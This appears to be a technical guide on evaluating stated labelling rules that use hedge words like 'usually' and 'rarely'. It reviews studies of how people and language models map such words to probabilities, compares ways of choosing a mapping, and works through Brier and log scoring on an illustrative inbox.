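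The gap between "rarely unimportant" and "usually important" in the provisional mapping resembles a gap in how people read such words. In the human averages that *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* uses, "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 15 points less than 100, and "probable" and "improbable" to 16 points less. The provisional values for "usually" and "rarely" add up to 20 points less. Setting "rarely" to 0.30 to mirror "usually" would make the mapping tidier but would reflect people's reading of the word less accurately.

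### Context and rare classes

The same word can stand for different numbers depending on the subject. In a standard example from research on quantifiers, "a few people" outside a cinema suggests more people than "a few people" outside a fire station, because cinemas normally draw bigger crowds. Factors other than expected frequency also affect how people interpret quantifiers. In *The role of context and functionality in the interpretation of quantifiers*, Newstead and Coventry had participants rate how well various quantifiers described the number of balls in a bowl. The ratings changed with the size of the balls even when the number stayed the same.

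The numbers people attach to probability words also vary with context. Wintle and colleagues compare their averages of 73% for "likely" and 29% for "unlikely" with averages of 54% and 44% in an earlier experiment that used sentences from climate reports. The gap between the two words was 44 points in their experiment and 10 in the earlier one, though the subject matter may not account for the whole difference, because the experiments also presented different official definitions. Dhami and Mandel write that words for low probabilities get higher numbers when they describe the chance of failure than when they describe the chance of success, and that words for high probabilities get lower ones. Those experiments concerned intelligence analysis, but the number people attach to "rarely" might differ in the same way between "I rarely miss an urgent email" and "I rarely spot an urgent email".

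Context affects the meaning of a hedge most when the class is rare. Suppose that the respondent marks only 2 of 100 emails as important: one of the 5 from the legal team and one of the 95 from everyone else. Its rule is "I often mark emails from the legal team important; otherwise I rarely do." "Often" seems natural here because one in five is ten times the base rate. But a mapping that assigns 0.66 to "often" and 0.10 to "rarely" predicts 5 × 0.66 + 95 × 0.10 = 12.8 important emails, more than six times the actual number.

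The word "rarely" accounts for 9.5 of the 12.8, even though it seems a reasonable word for a habit that occurs about once in 95 emails. Ordinary vocabulary doesn't distinguish well between small probabilities. Dhami and Mandel note that when people use words to convey probabilities below 0.1, readers infer much higher ones. The table above has no word between "rare" at 0.07 and "never" at 0.01. A respondent describing a rare class needs words from this part of the scale, and these are mostly negative words, which readers interpret least consistently. An evaluator who sees a poor score for such a rule should first check whether the forecasts for "rarely" are all too high. If they are, the respondent may have described its habits well, in words that the mapping converts to the wrong probabilities.

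### How language models read hedges

An evaluator may want a language model to supply the numbers, or may wonder whether human averages apply when the respondent is a language model. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* tests 19 models on 11 probability words and phrases, from "impossible" to "certain". The researchers asked each model ten times what probability, from 0 to 100, each expression conveys, and compared the answers with the human averages from Mosteller and Youtz.

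As a group, the models put the words in the same order as people did and gave nearly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give the other words higher numbers than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The upward shift looked about 2 points larger for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable", but the researchers call this difference suggestive rather than established. Because the models gave higher numbers to both words in a pair of opposites, their pairs came closer to adding up to 100. Their numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" fell 4 points short, compared with 15 for people.

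So a model that reads rules for an evaluator would probably assign somewhat higher probabilities than a human reader would. Peters and colleagues similarly found that two models gave unhedged claims a wider scope than laypeople did. But the human averages in this comparison date from 1990 or earlier, so people's usage may have changed since, and the researchers used only one wording of the instructions. They also tested no frequency adverbs or quantifiers, so we can only guess whether a model assigns "usually" too high a probability.

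Asking the models to explain their numbers usually made each model more consistent, but it didn't remove the upward shift, and it increased the disagreement between models. Sometimes it made the answers worse. When asked about "almost certain", gpt-oss-20b estimated the probability of the prompt's own text, explaining that such an exact pattern of quotation marks would rarely occur in ordinary text, and answered 1%. An evaluator who collects numbers this way should read at least some of the explanations.

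Belem and colleagues ran an earlier comparison with ten models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3. The models are outdated, but the experiment revealed a problem that testing words in isolation can't detect. On statements that couldn't be checked, such as the one about Maria's boss and her pets, seven of the ten models matched the human answers better than individual people matched one another. The models' answers also varied less than people's, so asking one model repeatedly would understate how much human readers disagree.

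The researchers then used general-knowledge statements, half of them true and half false. The task was still to estimate what the speaker believed, so the truth of the statement shouldn't have mattered. But the six best models' estimates for the same expression averaged 7 points lower when the statement was false. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. The gap was much smaller for people. On 400 further statements, it was about 6 to 17 points for nearly all the models.

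The same thing could happen with a stated rule. When a model reads "I usually mark an email important if it is from a colleague", its prior estimate of how often colleagues' emails are important could raise or lower its number for "usually". The forecast would then partly reflect the model's estimate, and the respondent's score would be better or worse because of it. Asking about "I usually put an item in class A if it has property B" avoids most of the problem, but it also removes context that a human reader would legitimately use.

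### How language models produce hedges

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* also tests models in both directions, from number to phrase and back. The researchers gave a model a number, asked for a word or short phrase that describes it, and then asked in a separate query what number that phrase represents. They did this 150 times per model and measured the average distance between the first number and the last. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average.

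GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Some of this error is unavoidable, because any model that uses a limited set of phrases has to round. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by 15 points, and GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen-14B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B all did worse than always answering 50. Mistral-7B's results were indistinguishable from chance. Some models were also inconsistent in their wording. Given the same number five times, the smaller of the two Gemma models used about three different phrases, while GPT-5.4 nearly always chose the same one.

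The test is an easy way to screen a respondent. If a model can't recover a number from its own word for it, there is little point in looking for the right value of its "usually". People as a group seem to pass a version of this test, since Reagan and colleagues got highly consistent results whether participants turned words into numbers or numbers into words. But passing is only a minimum requirement, because the test gives the respondent the number to describe, whereas someone stating a rule must first work out how often they do the thing.

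Duan and colleagues came closer to studying hedges in use. They had models answer questions while expressing uncertainty in words, and then worked out which number for each expression best predicted whether the answer was correct. The method chooses the numbers that minimise the log loss on a set of training questions, with a penalty for giving similar phrases very different values. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, the fitted numbers were often far from the human ones:

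| Expression | Fitted to GPT-4o's answers | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| confident | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| almost certain | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| think | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| very likely | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| likely | 0.00 | 0.66 |

The last row probably reflects only a few uses of "likely", since read literally it means that GPT-4o was wrong every time it used the word. "Very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all received exactly 0.355, which looks more like a by-product of the fitting than a fact about how GPT-4o talks. The prompt listed the expressions and told the model to include some in its answers, so it may have hedged where it otherwise wouldn't have. These individual values are therefore poor candidates for a mapping.

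Duan and colleagues measured how well the numbers separated correct answers from incorrect ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human averages did better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, so the models' hedges had something in common with human usage. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, the human averages scored 0.41 and the fitted numbers scored about 0.6. Numbers fitted to one model also worked reasonably well for others, with scores between 0.60 and 0.72.

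These hedges expressed confidence in a single answer, whereas a stated rule describes a frequency over many items. A model could be badly overconfident about science questions and still use "usually" sensibly for its own labelling. But the same distinction between a reader's number and a fitted one applies to the inbox. A human reader might take "usually" to mean 0.77, but fitting the word to the respondent's labels in the training half would give 0.80, the share of colleagues' emails that the respondent marked there. The fitted number would predict new labels slightly better, but it would still be 0.80 if the respondent had said "rarely", so a good score would no longer be evidence that the respondent chose the right word.

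## Choosing a mapping

An evaluator can get the number for "usually" in five ways:

- choose it in advance, by judgement
- take it from published averages of how people read the word
- ask the respondent
- ask independent readers what the stated rule implies
- learn it from labelled data that has no other role in the test

The choice of mapping affects what the score measures, because the probability a writer has in mind can be far from the one a reader infers. *Value of Precision* (2017) reports that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote to President Kennedy that a plan had "a fair chance of success", though they apparently put the chance nearer thirty percent. The general who wrote the report expected people to take the phrase as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable odds. Anyone scoring that sentence as a forecast would have to choose between the writer's probability and the reader's.

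### A table set by the analyst

The provisional values of 0.70 for "usually" and 0.10 for "rarely" go back to a table by Srivastava and colleagues, who chose the numbers by intuition:

| Probability | Words |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | never |
| 0.10 | seldom, rarely |
| 0.20 | occasionally, few |
| 0.30 | some, sometimes, frequently |
| 0.40 | many |
| 0.50 | half, often |
| 0.60 | majority, most |
| 0.70 | likely, usually, typically, normally, generally |
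| 0.95 | always, all, definitely, certainly |

A table like this takes no extra work, treats every respondent alike and is easy for other evaluators to reuse. But its numbers may not match how people use the words. For example, it puts "frequently" at 0.30 and "often" at 0.50, although Mosteller and Youtz found that people interpret them similarly. A respondent that wrote "I frequently mark emails from colleagues important" would get a bad forecast because of the table, not because of its own error.

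Srivastava and colleagues tested the table on 50 tasks with geometric shapes. Each shape had attributes such as a fill colour, a border and a size, and was labelled either "selected shape" or "other". A random process determined how strongly each attribute was associated with each label. Thirty online workers studied labelled samples and wrote statements to help other people sort the shapes without seeing the samples. They wrote roughly four statements per task, such as "Selected shapes occasionally have a yellow fill." A program used the table to convert the statements into probabilities, then trained a classifier to match those probabilities without using any labels. The table below compares the classifier's average accuracy on new shapes with that of several alternatives.

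| Who or what labelled the shapes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best possible classifier, knowing the random process | 0.831 |
| People who wrote the statements | 0.802 |
| Classifier using the table | 0.751 |
| Logistic regression trained on 8 labelled shapes | 0.737 |
| People who had only read the statements | 0.734 |
| Classifier with the table's values rounded to 0 or 1 | 0.679 |
| Classifier with one value for every word | 0.545 |
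| Random guessing | 0.524 |

The hedges mattered. When every hedge word had the same value, the classifier did little better than guessing, and rounding the values lowered its performance by 7 percentage points. Small changes to the values made little difference. The people who wrote the statements also did better than those who read them, so the statements didn't convey everything the writers knew, although Srivastava and colleagues suggest the readers may simply have been tired.

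However, these figures are for accuracy, which isn't a proper scoring rule and gives little evidence of whether 0.70 is the right number. In the illustrative inbox, any value above one half for "usually" and below one half for "rarely" correctly labels 86 of the 100 held-out emails, so accuracy can't distinguish 0.70 from 0.51 or 0.99. The values mattered in the shape tasks because the classifier weighed several statements against one another. The experiment therefore supports the rough order and spacing of the words in the table more than it supports the numbers.

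Srivastava and colleagues also checked the table against the workers' statements by calculating, for six words, how often each statement held in the labelled shapes. The frequencies for "rarely" and "often" were roughly the same as their values in the table. "Likely" went with a much higher frequency than 0.70, and "sometimes" covered such a wide range that a single number would represent it poorly. This comparison shows how people use the words to describe something they have seen, whereas most surveys ask how people read them. The average reader puts "likely" at about 0.66 to 0.75, so these writers seem to have used it for higher frequencies than readers would infer. However, the workers were describing randomly generated labels, and people may hedge differently about their own habits.

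### Published norms

Published averages have the advantage of coming from many people rather than from the evaluator. Their main limits, described in the previous section, are that they mostly cover probability words and average over large differences between people.

Tables of human averages also depend on choices by whoever compiled them. For "likely", Duan and colleagues used the mean of 0.72 from one survey and the midpoint of a range from 0.55 to 0.85, which is 0.70, from another study. They also rescaled ratings from a seven-point scale and gave some studies more weight than others, partly for their "prominence". Their final value for "likely" was 0.66. Someone else could reasonably compile a different table from the same studies, so an evaluator should name the table and use it unchanged.

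A published table is easier to justify if the respondent learned its hedges from that table, because the table's values are then close to what the respondent means. For an ordinary respondent, they are only a guess. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024) describes models trained to express their confidence in words according to a published table. The researchers used the same table to convert the words back into probabilities, then calculated Brier scores on held-out questions. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) likewise takes its hedges from a meta-analysis of 35 expressions and uses a language model to judge the answers on a matching scale.

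### Asking the respondent

The evaluator can ask the respondent either of two questions:

- "What percentage do you mean by 'usually'?"
- "What percentage of emails from colleagues do you mark important?"

The first question asks about a word, and the answer applies to every clause that contains it. The second asks for a frequency, and the answer replaces the hedge in one clause. The answers may differ, since a respondent that says "usually" means about 70% might still put its own rate for colleagues at 85%. The second answer will probably predict the labels better, but the first is a better test of the rule as the respondent worded it. In either case it helps to define the ends of the scale, as *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* does by telling models that 0 means never and 100 means always.

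The best time to ask is right after the respondent states the rule. In the illustrative inbox, the respondent has by then labelled the training half but none of the held-out emails. It can draw on what it remembers of the training half, which is fine because it doesn't have to predict those labels.

If the evaluator asks for the number after the respondent has labelled the held-out emails, the respondent may remember marking about four in five of the emails from colleagues and answer "80%". The number would then come from the labels it is supposed to predict, even if the respondent is honest. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, expect forecasters to remember "fair chance" as a high probability if the event happened and a low one if it didn't. Only the number given before labelling should go into the score,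 but a later answer can still be worth collecting, because a change suggests that the respondent learned something about itself by labelling.

With a language model, the evaluator can ask for the numbers in a conversation that doesn't contain the held-out labels, so the labels can't influence the answers. The numbers may vary between conversations, so the evaluator should ask several times and decide beforehand how to combine the answers.

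The respondent is better placed than anyone else to choose a number for its own hedging word, even though it may well have had no number in mind until it was asked. If it knows that the evaluator will use a proper scoring rule, it also has no reason to distort its answer, because it gets its best expected score by reporting the frequency it expects.

### Words, numbers or both

Should the respondent put a number in the rule itself, as in "I usually (about 80% of the time) mark emails from colleagues important"? In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) ran a relevant experiment with 1,202 adults in the United States and Canada. Participants first saw NATO's table for intelligence reports, in which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%. They then read an analyst's judgement that it was likely (or unlikely) that half of a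 group of displaced civilians would survive (or die). Some saw only the word, some only the range and some both, and all estimated the probability the analyst meant.

| What participants saw | Best estimate inside NATO's range | Best estimate of 49–51% |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 39.9% | 37.2% |
| Range only | 69.2% | 5.8% |
| Word and range | 69.0% | 9.0% |

Showing the range with the word helped a lot, but no more than showing the range alone. The table did little to help people who then saw only the word. Those given a version of the table without percentages made about the same best estimates as those given the full version.

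Many of the answers near 50% probably meant "I don't know". About 11% of the people who saw only a word put their lowest, best and highest estimates all at around 50%, which suggests that they couldn't turn the word into a number. The phrase "half of these civilians" may also have suggested 50% to people, though it had much less effect on those who saw a range.

Evaluators should ask for a number in the stated rule itself, since handing out a table of definitions is unlikely to be enough. The respondent can keep its hedge, because the word did no measurable harm next to a range, but the evaluator should use the number. However, the experiment tested whether readers recover what a writer means, and a respondent can state a clear number that is wrong about its own behaviour.

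### Numbers from independent readers

If the respondent is no longer available, or if the evaluator wants to know what a reader would learn from the rule, other people can supply the probabilities. Lehner and colleagues developed a method for doing this with political forecasts. They list the events that a document forecasts, in wording close to the original. Several readers estimate the probability that the document implies for each event, and the researchers average their estimates. Other people, who have seen neither the document nor the estimates, check whether each event happened. The researchers can then score the averages like any other numerical forecasts.

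They tried the method on 14 documents: nine by the company Stratfor, three by the publisher Jane's and two US National Intelligence Estimates. These contained 237 forecast events. For all but one event, most readers could give a number. Three people read every document, and for the 201 events that all three rated, the intraclass correlation was 0.702. This statistic measures agreement between raters and reaches 1 when they all give the same numbers. Six people read the two intelligence estimates, and their agreement was lower, at 0.623.

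Some readers gave consistently higher numbers than others. The three main readers' averages ranged from 0.619 to 0.711, so if only one person reads the rules, a respondent's forecasts could differ by about 9 percentage points depending on who that person is. An evaluator who compares several respondents should have the same people read all the rules.

The averages were fairly well calibrated. They differed from the observed frequencies by about 11 points on average, similar to the difference found in studies where political analysts gave their own numbers. The main error measure was the mean absolute error, which Lehner and colleagues don't claim is a proper scoring rule. Numbers obtained this way therefore seem to preserve much of what the writers knew.

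An average can also hide a disagreement. When asked whether Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq, the readers gave probabilities of 0.70, 0.30 and 0.50. They disagreed about what the document implied, but their average of 0.50 looks like a forecast of even odds. The evaluator should therefore report the spread next to the average.

Stated rules are easier to score than political documents in one way, because the respondent's labels determine the outcomes. Lehner and colleagues needed people to judge the outcomes, and these judges agreed only 79% of the time. But their method left out conditional forecasts, and nearly every clause of a stated rule is conditional. The question to readers must therefore include the condition: "According to this rule, how many of 100 emails from colleagues would this person mark important?"

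### Keeping readers' beliefs out of their answers

Human readers' own expectations about a subject can shift the numbers they give, as the previous section described for language models. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) asked five experienced analysts to read intelligence reports and estimate the probabilities that the reports implied for 99 events. They tried to prevent such shifts by telling the analysts to "consider only what is written in the analytical product". The analysts also gave their own probability for each event before reading the report.

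The instruction only partly worked. A reader's own probability and their reading of the report fell on the same side of the group's average reading 61% of the time, where 50% would indicate no influence. The readers also disagreed a lot. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, their readings were 50 points or more apart.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, thinks the problem is worse than that. He found a correlation of 0.52 between readers' own probabilities and their readings of the reports, and argued that people can't just set aside a number they have recently written down. Moreover, the best reader had a mean Brier score of 0.145 and the worst 0.362, so the apparent accuracy of a report depended heavily on who read it. (The readers didn't all answer the same questions, which may explain part of that gap.)

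Lehner and Stastny (2019) replied in *A response to Mandel’s (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)* that readers' own probabilities would correlate with their readings even without bias, because both are about the same events. Similarly, a person's guesses at each month's temperature would resemble a forecast they had copied down, because both would have summer warmer than winter. As a baseline, Lehner and Stastny correlated each reader's own probabilities with other readers' readings, which gave 0.26. The correlation with the reader's own readings was 0.43. From the difference, they estimated that bias explains roughly 12% of the variation in the readings.

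That baseline seems right, and 12% is tolerable if the evaluator averages over several readers. But Mandel's point about the order of the questions still holds. An evaluator who wants readers' own estimates can easily act on it by collecting them afterwards or from different people.

Lehner and Stastny also deny that a text has one correct numerical meaning. An author who wrote "fair chance" may have meant nothing more precise, so Lehner and Stastny score the report as its readers understood it. This is sensible for a published report but less suitable for testing whether a respondent knows its own behaviour, because a misreading then counts against the respondent.

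The same precautions apply to human readers and language models:

- Show the whole clause. According to *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025), experts rated isolated hedges inconsistently, and "probably pneumonia" conveys a different certainty from "probably pneumonia given patient history". The researchers therefore had language models compare whole sentences in pairs.
- Tell readers to report what the rule implies even if they find it implausible, and let them skip a clause they can't interpret. If 37% of readers answered 50% for want of a better idea and the rest answered 77%, the mean would fall to 67%.
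- Include some readers who know nothing about the subject, as Lehner and colleagues recommend, and check whether their numbers differ from those of the experts.
- Give a few readers the clause with the hedge blanked out. If their numbers are about the same as everyone else's, the readers are probably reporting their own expectations about email.

A language model should read each rule in a new conversation, without the labels or the other readers' answers.

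### Values learned from labelled data

A mapping can also come from data on how often hedged statements turn out to hold. *LaSQuE* (Ghosh, Menon and Srivastava, 2022) tested three ways for a classifier to learn the values during training, using synthetic tasks from the *CLUES* benchmark. The first started from the table by Srivastava and colleagues and adjusted it. The second started from random values. The third used only the order of the words, such as "likely" being stronger than "often", with a penalty for breaking that order.

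| Version | Gain in accuracy over an earlier model without hedge values |
|---|---|
| Starting from the table | 5.0 points |
| Starting from random values | 2 points |
| Given the order of the words | 5.2 points |

The version that started from the table's values ended up close to them. This is little evidence for the table, because *CLUES* had used the same values to generate its synthetic tasks. The version that started from random values didn't recover the table's values, or even a sensible order, except on simple tasks. The most accurate version sorted the words into three clusters: above 0.95, around 0.7 and near zero. It distinguished little between words within a cluster, whereas the original table has finer steps. A classifier can evidently do well with values that would make poor probability forecasts.

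Han and colleagues also trained a classifier that learned how much certainty to attach to each explanation. Its average certainty for each hedge correlated only weakly (0.271) with the values in the table. It was higher than the table's value for "often" and lower for "likely". These learned values depend on everything else the classifier does, so they are hard to interpret as the meaning of a word.

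Measuring the frequencies directly is safer. An evaluator could collect stated rules from many other respondents, find every clause with "usually", and calculate how often each clause held in its author's labels. The average would show what frequency people generally mean by the word. If the respondent being scored uses the word very differently, its score will be worse, which is appropriate if the aim is to test whether its words would inform a stranger. To allow for a personal vocabulary, the evaluator could instead calculate the average from that respondent's rules for other tasks, such as sorting calendar invitations.

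Either approach takes a lot of data. A share of 0.80 measured on 40 emails has a standard error of about 0.06, and people's use of "usually" also varies from clause to clause. Fitting the word to the training half of the same inbox would take less data but, for the reason given in the previous section, wouldn't test the choice of word.

### Tuning on the held-out items

Whatever the source of the numbers, the evaluator must choose them without using the held-out labels. Suppose the respondent had stated its rule backwards: "I rarely mark an email important if it is from a colleague; otherwise I usually do." An evaluator who picked the numbers that best fit the held-out emails would set "rarely" to 0.80 and "usually" to 0.10. The backwards rule would then give exactly the right frequency for both groups of emails, and the respondent would get an excellent score even though it described the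 opposite of what it does.

Requiring "usually" to be higher than "rarely" would rule out this absurd result. For the backwards rule, the evaluator could then do no better than move both words close to the base rate, about 0.38. But with the respondent's actual rule, tuning would still move "usually" from 0.70 to 0.80, and the respondent would get credit for a frequency that the evaluator had looked up. Srivastava and colleagues kept their intuitive values even after seeing that some didn't match the observed frequencies, because they considered using the labels to set the values a form of overfitting that would bias the evaluation.

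An evaluator can tune a mapping without fitting any numbers, for example by trying three published tables and reporting the one with the best score, or by dropping a reader whose numbers scored badly.

### Which source to use, and what to fix first

For testing how well a respondent can describe its own labelling, a reasonable order of preference is:

1. The respondent's own numbers, given with the rule.
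2. The average of several independent readers. This moves to first place if the question is how much the rule would tell someone else.
3. Frequencies measured on other respondents' rules for similar tasks, if there are enough of them.
4. Published norms.
5. The analyst's own table, mainly for words that no other source covers.

Some evaluators may prefer published norms when there are hundreds of rules, because using them is cheaper and easier to reproduce than asking readers. The illustrative inbox keeps 0.70 and 0.10 from the bottom of the list because its respondent gave no numbers and the table is simple and public. The section "Testing whether the result depends on the mapping" tries other values.

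Before anyone looks at the held-out labels, the evaluator should write down and date:

- a number for every hedge in the rule and for clauses without one, none of them exactly 0 or 1
- a procedure for words that the chosen source lacks, such as the halving rule for "very"
- the exact question put to the respondent or the readers, and when they answered it
- how to combine several answers, including what to do with skipped clauses and suspicious answers of 50%
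- the forecasts for silent cases and overlapping clauses
- which mapping gives the headline score, and which others the evaluator will report next to it

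## Computing the Brier and log scores

Once every held-out email has a forecast, the scores take only simple arithmetic. Let p be the forecast probability that the respondent marks an email important, and let o be 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. The loss for one email is:

- Brier: (p − o)²
- Log: −ln(p) if o = 1, or −ln(1 − p) if o = 0

Each score is the average loss over all held-out emails, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.50 always has a loss of 0.25 under the Brier score and 0.693 under the log score. The worst possible Brier loss is 1, while the log loss has no upper limit.

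The illustrative rule forecasts 0.70 for the 40 emails from colleagues and 0.10 for the other 60.

| Sender and label | Emails | Brier loss each | Brier total | Log loss each | Log total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague, marked | 32 | 0.09 | 2.88 | 0.357 | 11.41 |
| Colleague, not marked | 8 | 0.49 | 3.92 | 1.204 | 9.63 |
| Anyone else, marked | 6 | 0.81 | 4.86 | 2.303 | 13.82 |
| Anyone else, not marked | 54 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.105 | 5.69 |
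| All | 100 | | 12.20 | | 40.55 |

Dividing the totals by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.122 and a log score of 0.406. The 14 exceptions make up 72% of the Brier total and 58% of the log total.

Published Brier scores aren't always on the same scale. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) added the squared errors for both classes, "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the modern figure. His ten example forecasts scored 0.19, which is 0.095 by the formula above. The inbox would score 0.244 by his formula. *RCProb* (2026), which extracts probabilistic rules from machine-learning models and scores them on held-out records, still uses the doubled version, so it helps to state the formula next to the result.

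### Why the true frequency scores best

A scoring rule is proper if forecasting the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) set out the general theory in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, an early version of their standard 2007 article. With two classes, simple algebra is enough to check whether a rule is proper.

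Suppose the respondent marks a share q of some group of emails and the forecast for each is p. The Brier loss is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² otherwise, so the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecast doesn't affect q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper.

The log score goes back to Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted in 1992), which suggested it as a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates. Its expected loss also splits into two parts, as *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) notes:

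- the entropy of q, −q ln(q) − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which is the expected loss of someone who forecasts q exactly
- the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q, q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which is the extra loss from forecasting p instead

The divergence is zero at p = q and positive everywhere else. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) proves this by taking the slope of the expected loss, which is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)). The slope is negative below q and positive above it, so the loss falls until p reaches q and then rises.

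Hoessly (2025) points out in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that, under the Brier score, an error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the expected loss whatever the true probability is. Under the log score, the loss added by an error of that size depends on the true probability. Forecasting 0.70 when the truth is 0.80 adds 0.026, but forecasting 0.01 when the truth is 0.11 adds 0.169. This matters for rare classes, where a mapping can easily make an error like the second one.

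Absolute error, |p − o|, isn't a proper score. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds show in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that its expected value is q + p(1 − 2q). At q = 0.8 this is 0.8 − 0.6p, so the expected loss is 0.32 for the honest forecast of 0.8 but only 0.20 for a forecast of 1. In the inbox, "usually" and "rarely" have an average absolute error of 0.26, and forecasts of exactly 1 and 0 would reduce it to 0.14. An evaluator who used this measure would therefore reward respondents for leaving out their hedges.

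Kučinskas and colleagues recommend a rescaled Brier score, (1 − √Brier) × 100%, because squared probabilities are hard to interpret. The inbox would score 65%. They say this index is also strictly proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. But a reader of their post replied that with a single forecast, the index is just one minus the absolute error. The reader is right, and the index is not strictly proper in that case, because propriety depends on the expected score, and taking the square root can change which forecast has the best expected score. With a hundred emails the distortion should be small, so the index seems fine for presenting a result, but in any incentive scheme the evaluator should use the Brier score itself.

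### What the Brier score is made of

Evaluators usually split the Brier score into three parts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, give the formula:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

| Part | Calculation for the inbox | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.38 × 0.62 | 0.2356 |
| Discrimination | 0.40 × (0.80 − 0.38)² + 0.60 × (0.10 − 0.38)² | 0.1176 |
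| Miscalibration | 0.40 × (0.70 − 0.80)² + 0.60 × (0.10 − 0.10)² | 0.0040 |

Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so it doesn't measure anything about the rule. It is also why Brier scores from different inboxes aren't comparable. If the respondent marked only 2 emails in 100, uncertainty would be 0.0196, and even a useless rule could score far better than 0.122.

Discrimination measures how much the labels differ between the rule's groups. It depends on the rule's conditions, not its hedges. The backwards rule, "rarely" for colleagues and "usually" for everyone else, has the same discrimination of 0.1176 because it also separates colleagues from other senders. But its miscalibration is 0.412, which brings its Brier score to 0.530.

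Miscalibration is the part of the score that depends on the hedges and the mapping. All of the 0.004 comes from reading "usually" as 0.70 when the frequency was 0.80, and the score doesn't distinguish an error in the respondent's hedge from an error in the mapping. The amount is also close to what chance would produce. Even if a forecaster knew the true probabilities, the observed shares would differ slightly from them, and with these numbers of emails the average miscalibration would be about 0.0025.

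If several clauses use the same hedge, the evaluator should calculate these parts separately for each clause. With "usually" scored as 0.70, two "usually" clauses that hold 55% and 85% of the time would look perfectly calibrated when pooled, provided they covered the same number of emails.

Mandel and Barnes applied the formula to 1,514 forecasts by intelligence analysts, who had assigned numbers to their probability terms. The Brier score was 0.074, with uncertainty of 0.240, discrimination of 0.182 and miscalibration of 0.016. Discrimination was 76% of uncertainty, compared with 50% in the inbox, so the analysts separated events from non-events better than the rule separates important emails from unimportant ones. Their calibration was worse than the rule's, mainly because they were underconfident. The total score alone doesn't show this difference, and Hoessly likewise warns that a low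 Brier score doesn't prove good calibration.

### Scoring the silent cases

If the respondent had stated only "I usually mark an email important if it is from a colleague", the score would depend on how the evaluator treats the other 60 emails.

| Forecast for the 60 other emails | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38, the base rate | 0.169 | 0.527 |
| 0.30, the mirror image of the clause | 0.146 | 0.475 |
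| 0.17 (one sixth), which makes the average forecast equal the base rate | 0.125 | 0.416 |
| 0.10, from the full rule's second clause | 0.122 | 0.406 |

The first three rows use the same wording, but their Brier scores differ by up to 0.044, which is eleven times the full rule's miscalibration. With the 0.17 treatment, the one-clause rule scores almost as well as the full rule, even though the respondent never mentioned other senders.

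Leaving out vague statements can also make a forecaster's score look better. Mandel and Barnes initially excluded the roughly 16% of forecasts that used words such as "could" or "might" without a number. When they included these with a probability of 0.50, the Brier score rose by about 31%, from 0.074 to 0.097, which they still considered very good.

### Saying "always" instead of "usually"

Suppose another respondent gives the same labels but states its rule as "I always mark an email important if it is from a colleague; otherwise I never do." The provisional table assigns 0.95 to "always" and 0.05 to "never."

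| Stated rule | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| "usually" and "rarely" (0.70 and 0.10) | 0.122 | 0.406 |
| "always" and "never" (0.95 and 0.05) | 0.129 | 0.464 |
| The observed frequencies (0.80 and 0.10) | 0.118 | 0.395 |

Overclaiming raises the Brier score by about 5% and the log score by about 14%. The difference is clearer if we measure how much each rule's score exceeds that of the observed frequencies, the best possible forecast that depends only on the sender. The overclaiming rule's excess is 2.6 times the hedged rule's under the Brier score and 6.6 times under the log score.

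The two scores can also rank rules differently. Compared with the overclaiming rule, a rule that gave forecasts of 0.70 and 0.25 would have a worse Brier score, 0.136, but a better log score, 0.449.

### Forecasts of exactly 0 or 1

If the mapping set "always" to 1 and "never" to 0, the Brier score would be 0.140, but the log score would be infinite. *Probabilistic supervised learning* (2018) notes that one exception is enough to make the log score infinite, and the inbox has 14. A mapping without zeros and ones avoids the problem for ordinary hedges. The problem can still occur when a respondent gives its own number ("100% of the time"), when the algebra for silent cases gives zero, or when a fitted model outputs exactly 0 or 1.

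The usual remedy is clipping, which moves any forecast below some limit up to that limit and any forecast above one minus the limit down to that. The choice of limit makes a large difference to the score for "always" and "never":

| Limit | Log score for forecasts of 1 and 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1.934 |
| 0.001 | 0.968 |
| 0.01 | 0.653 |
| 0.05 | 0.464 |
| 0.14 | 0.405 |

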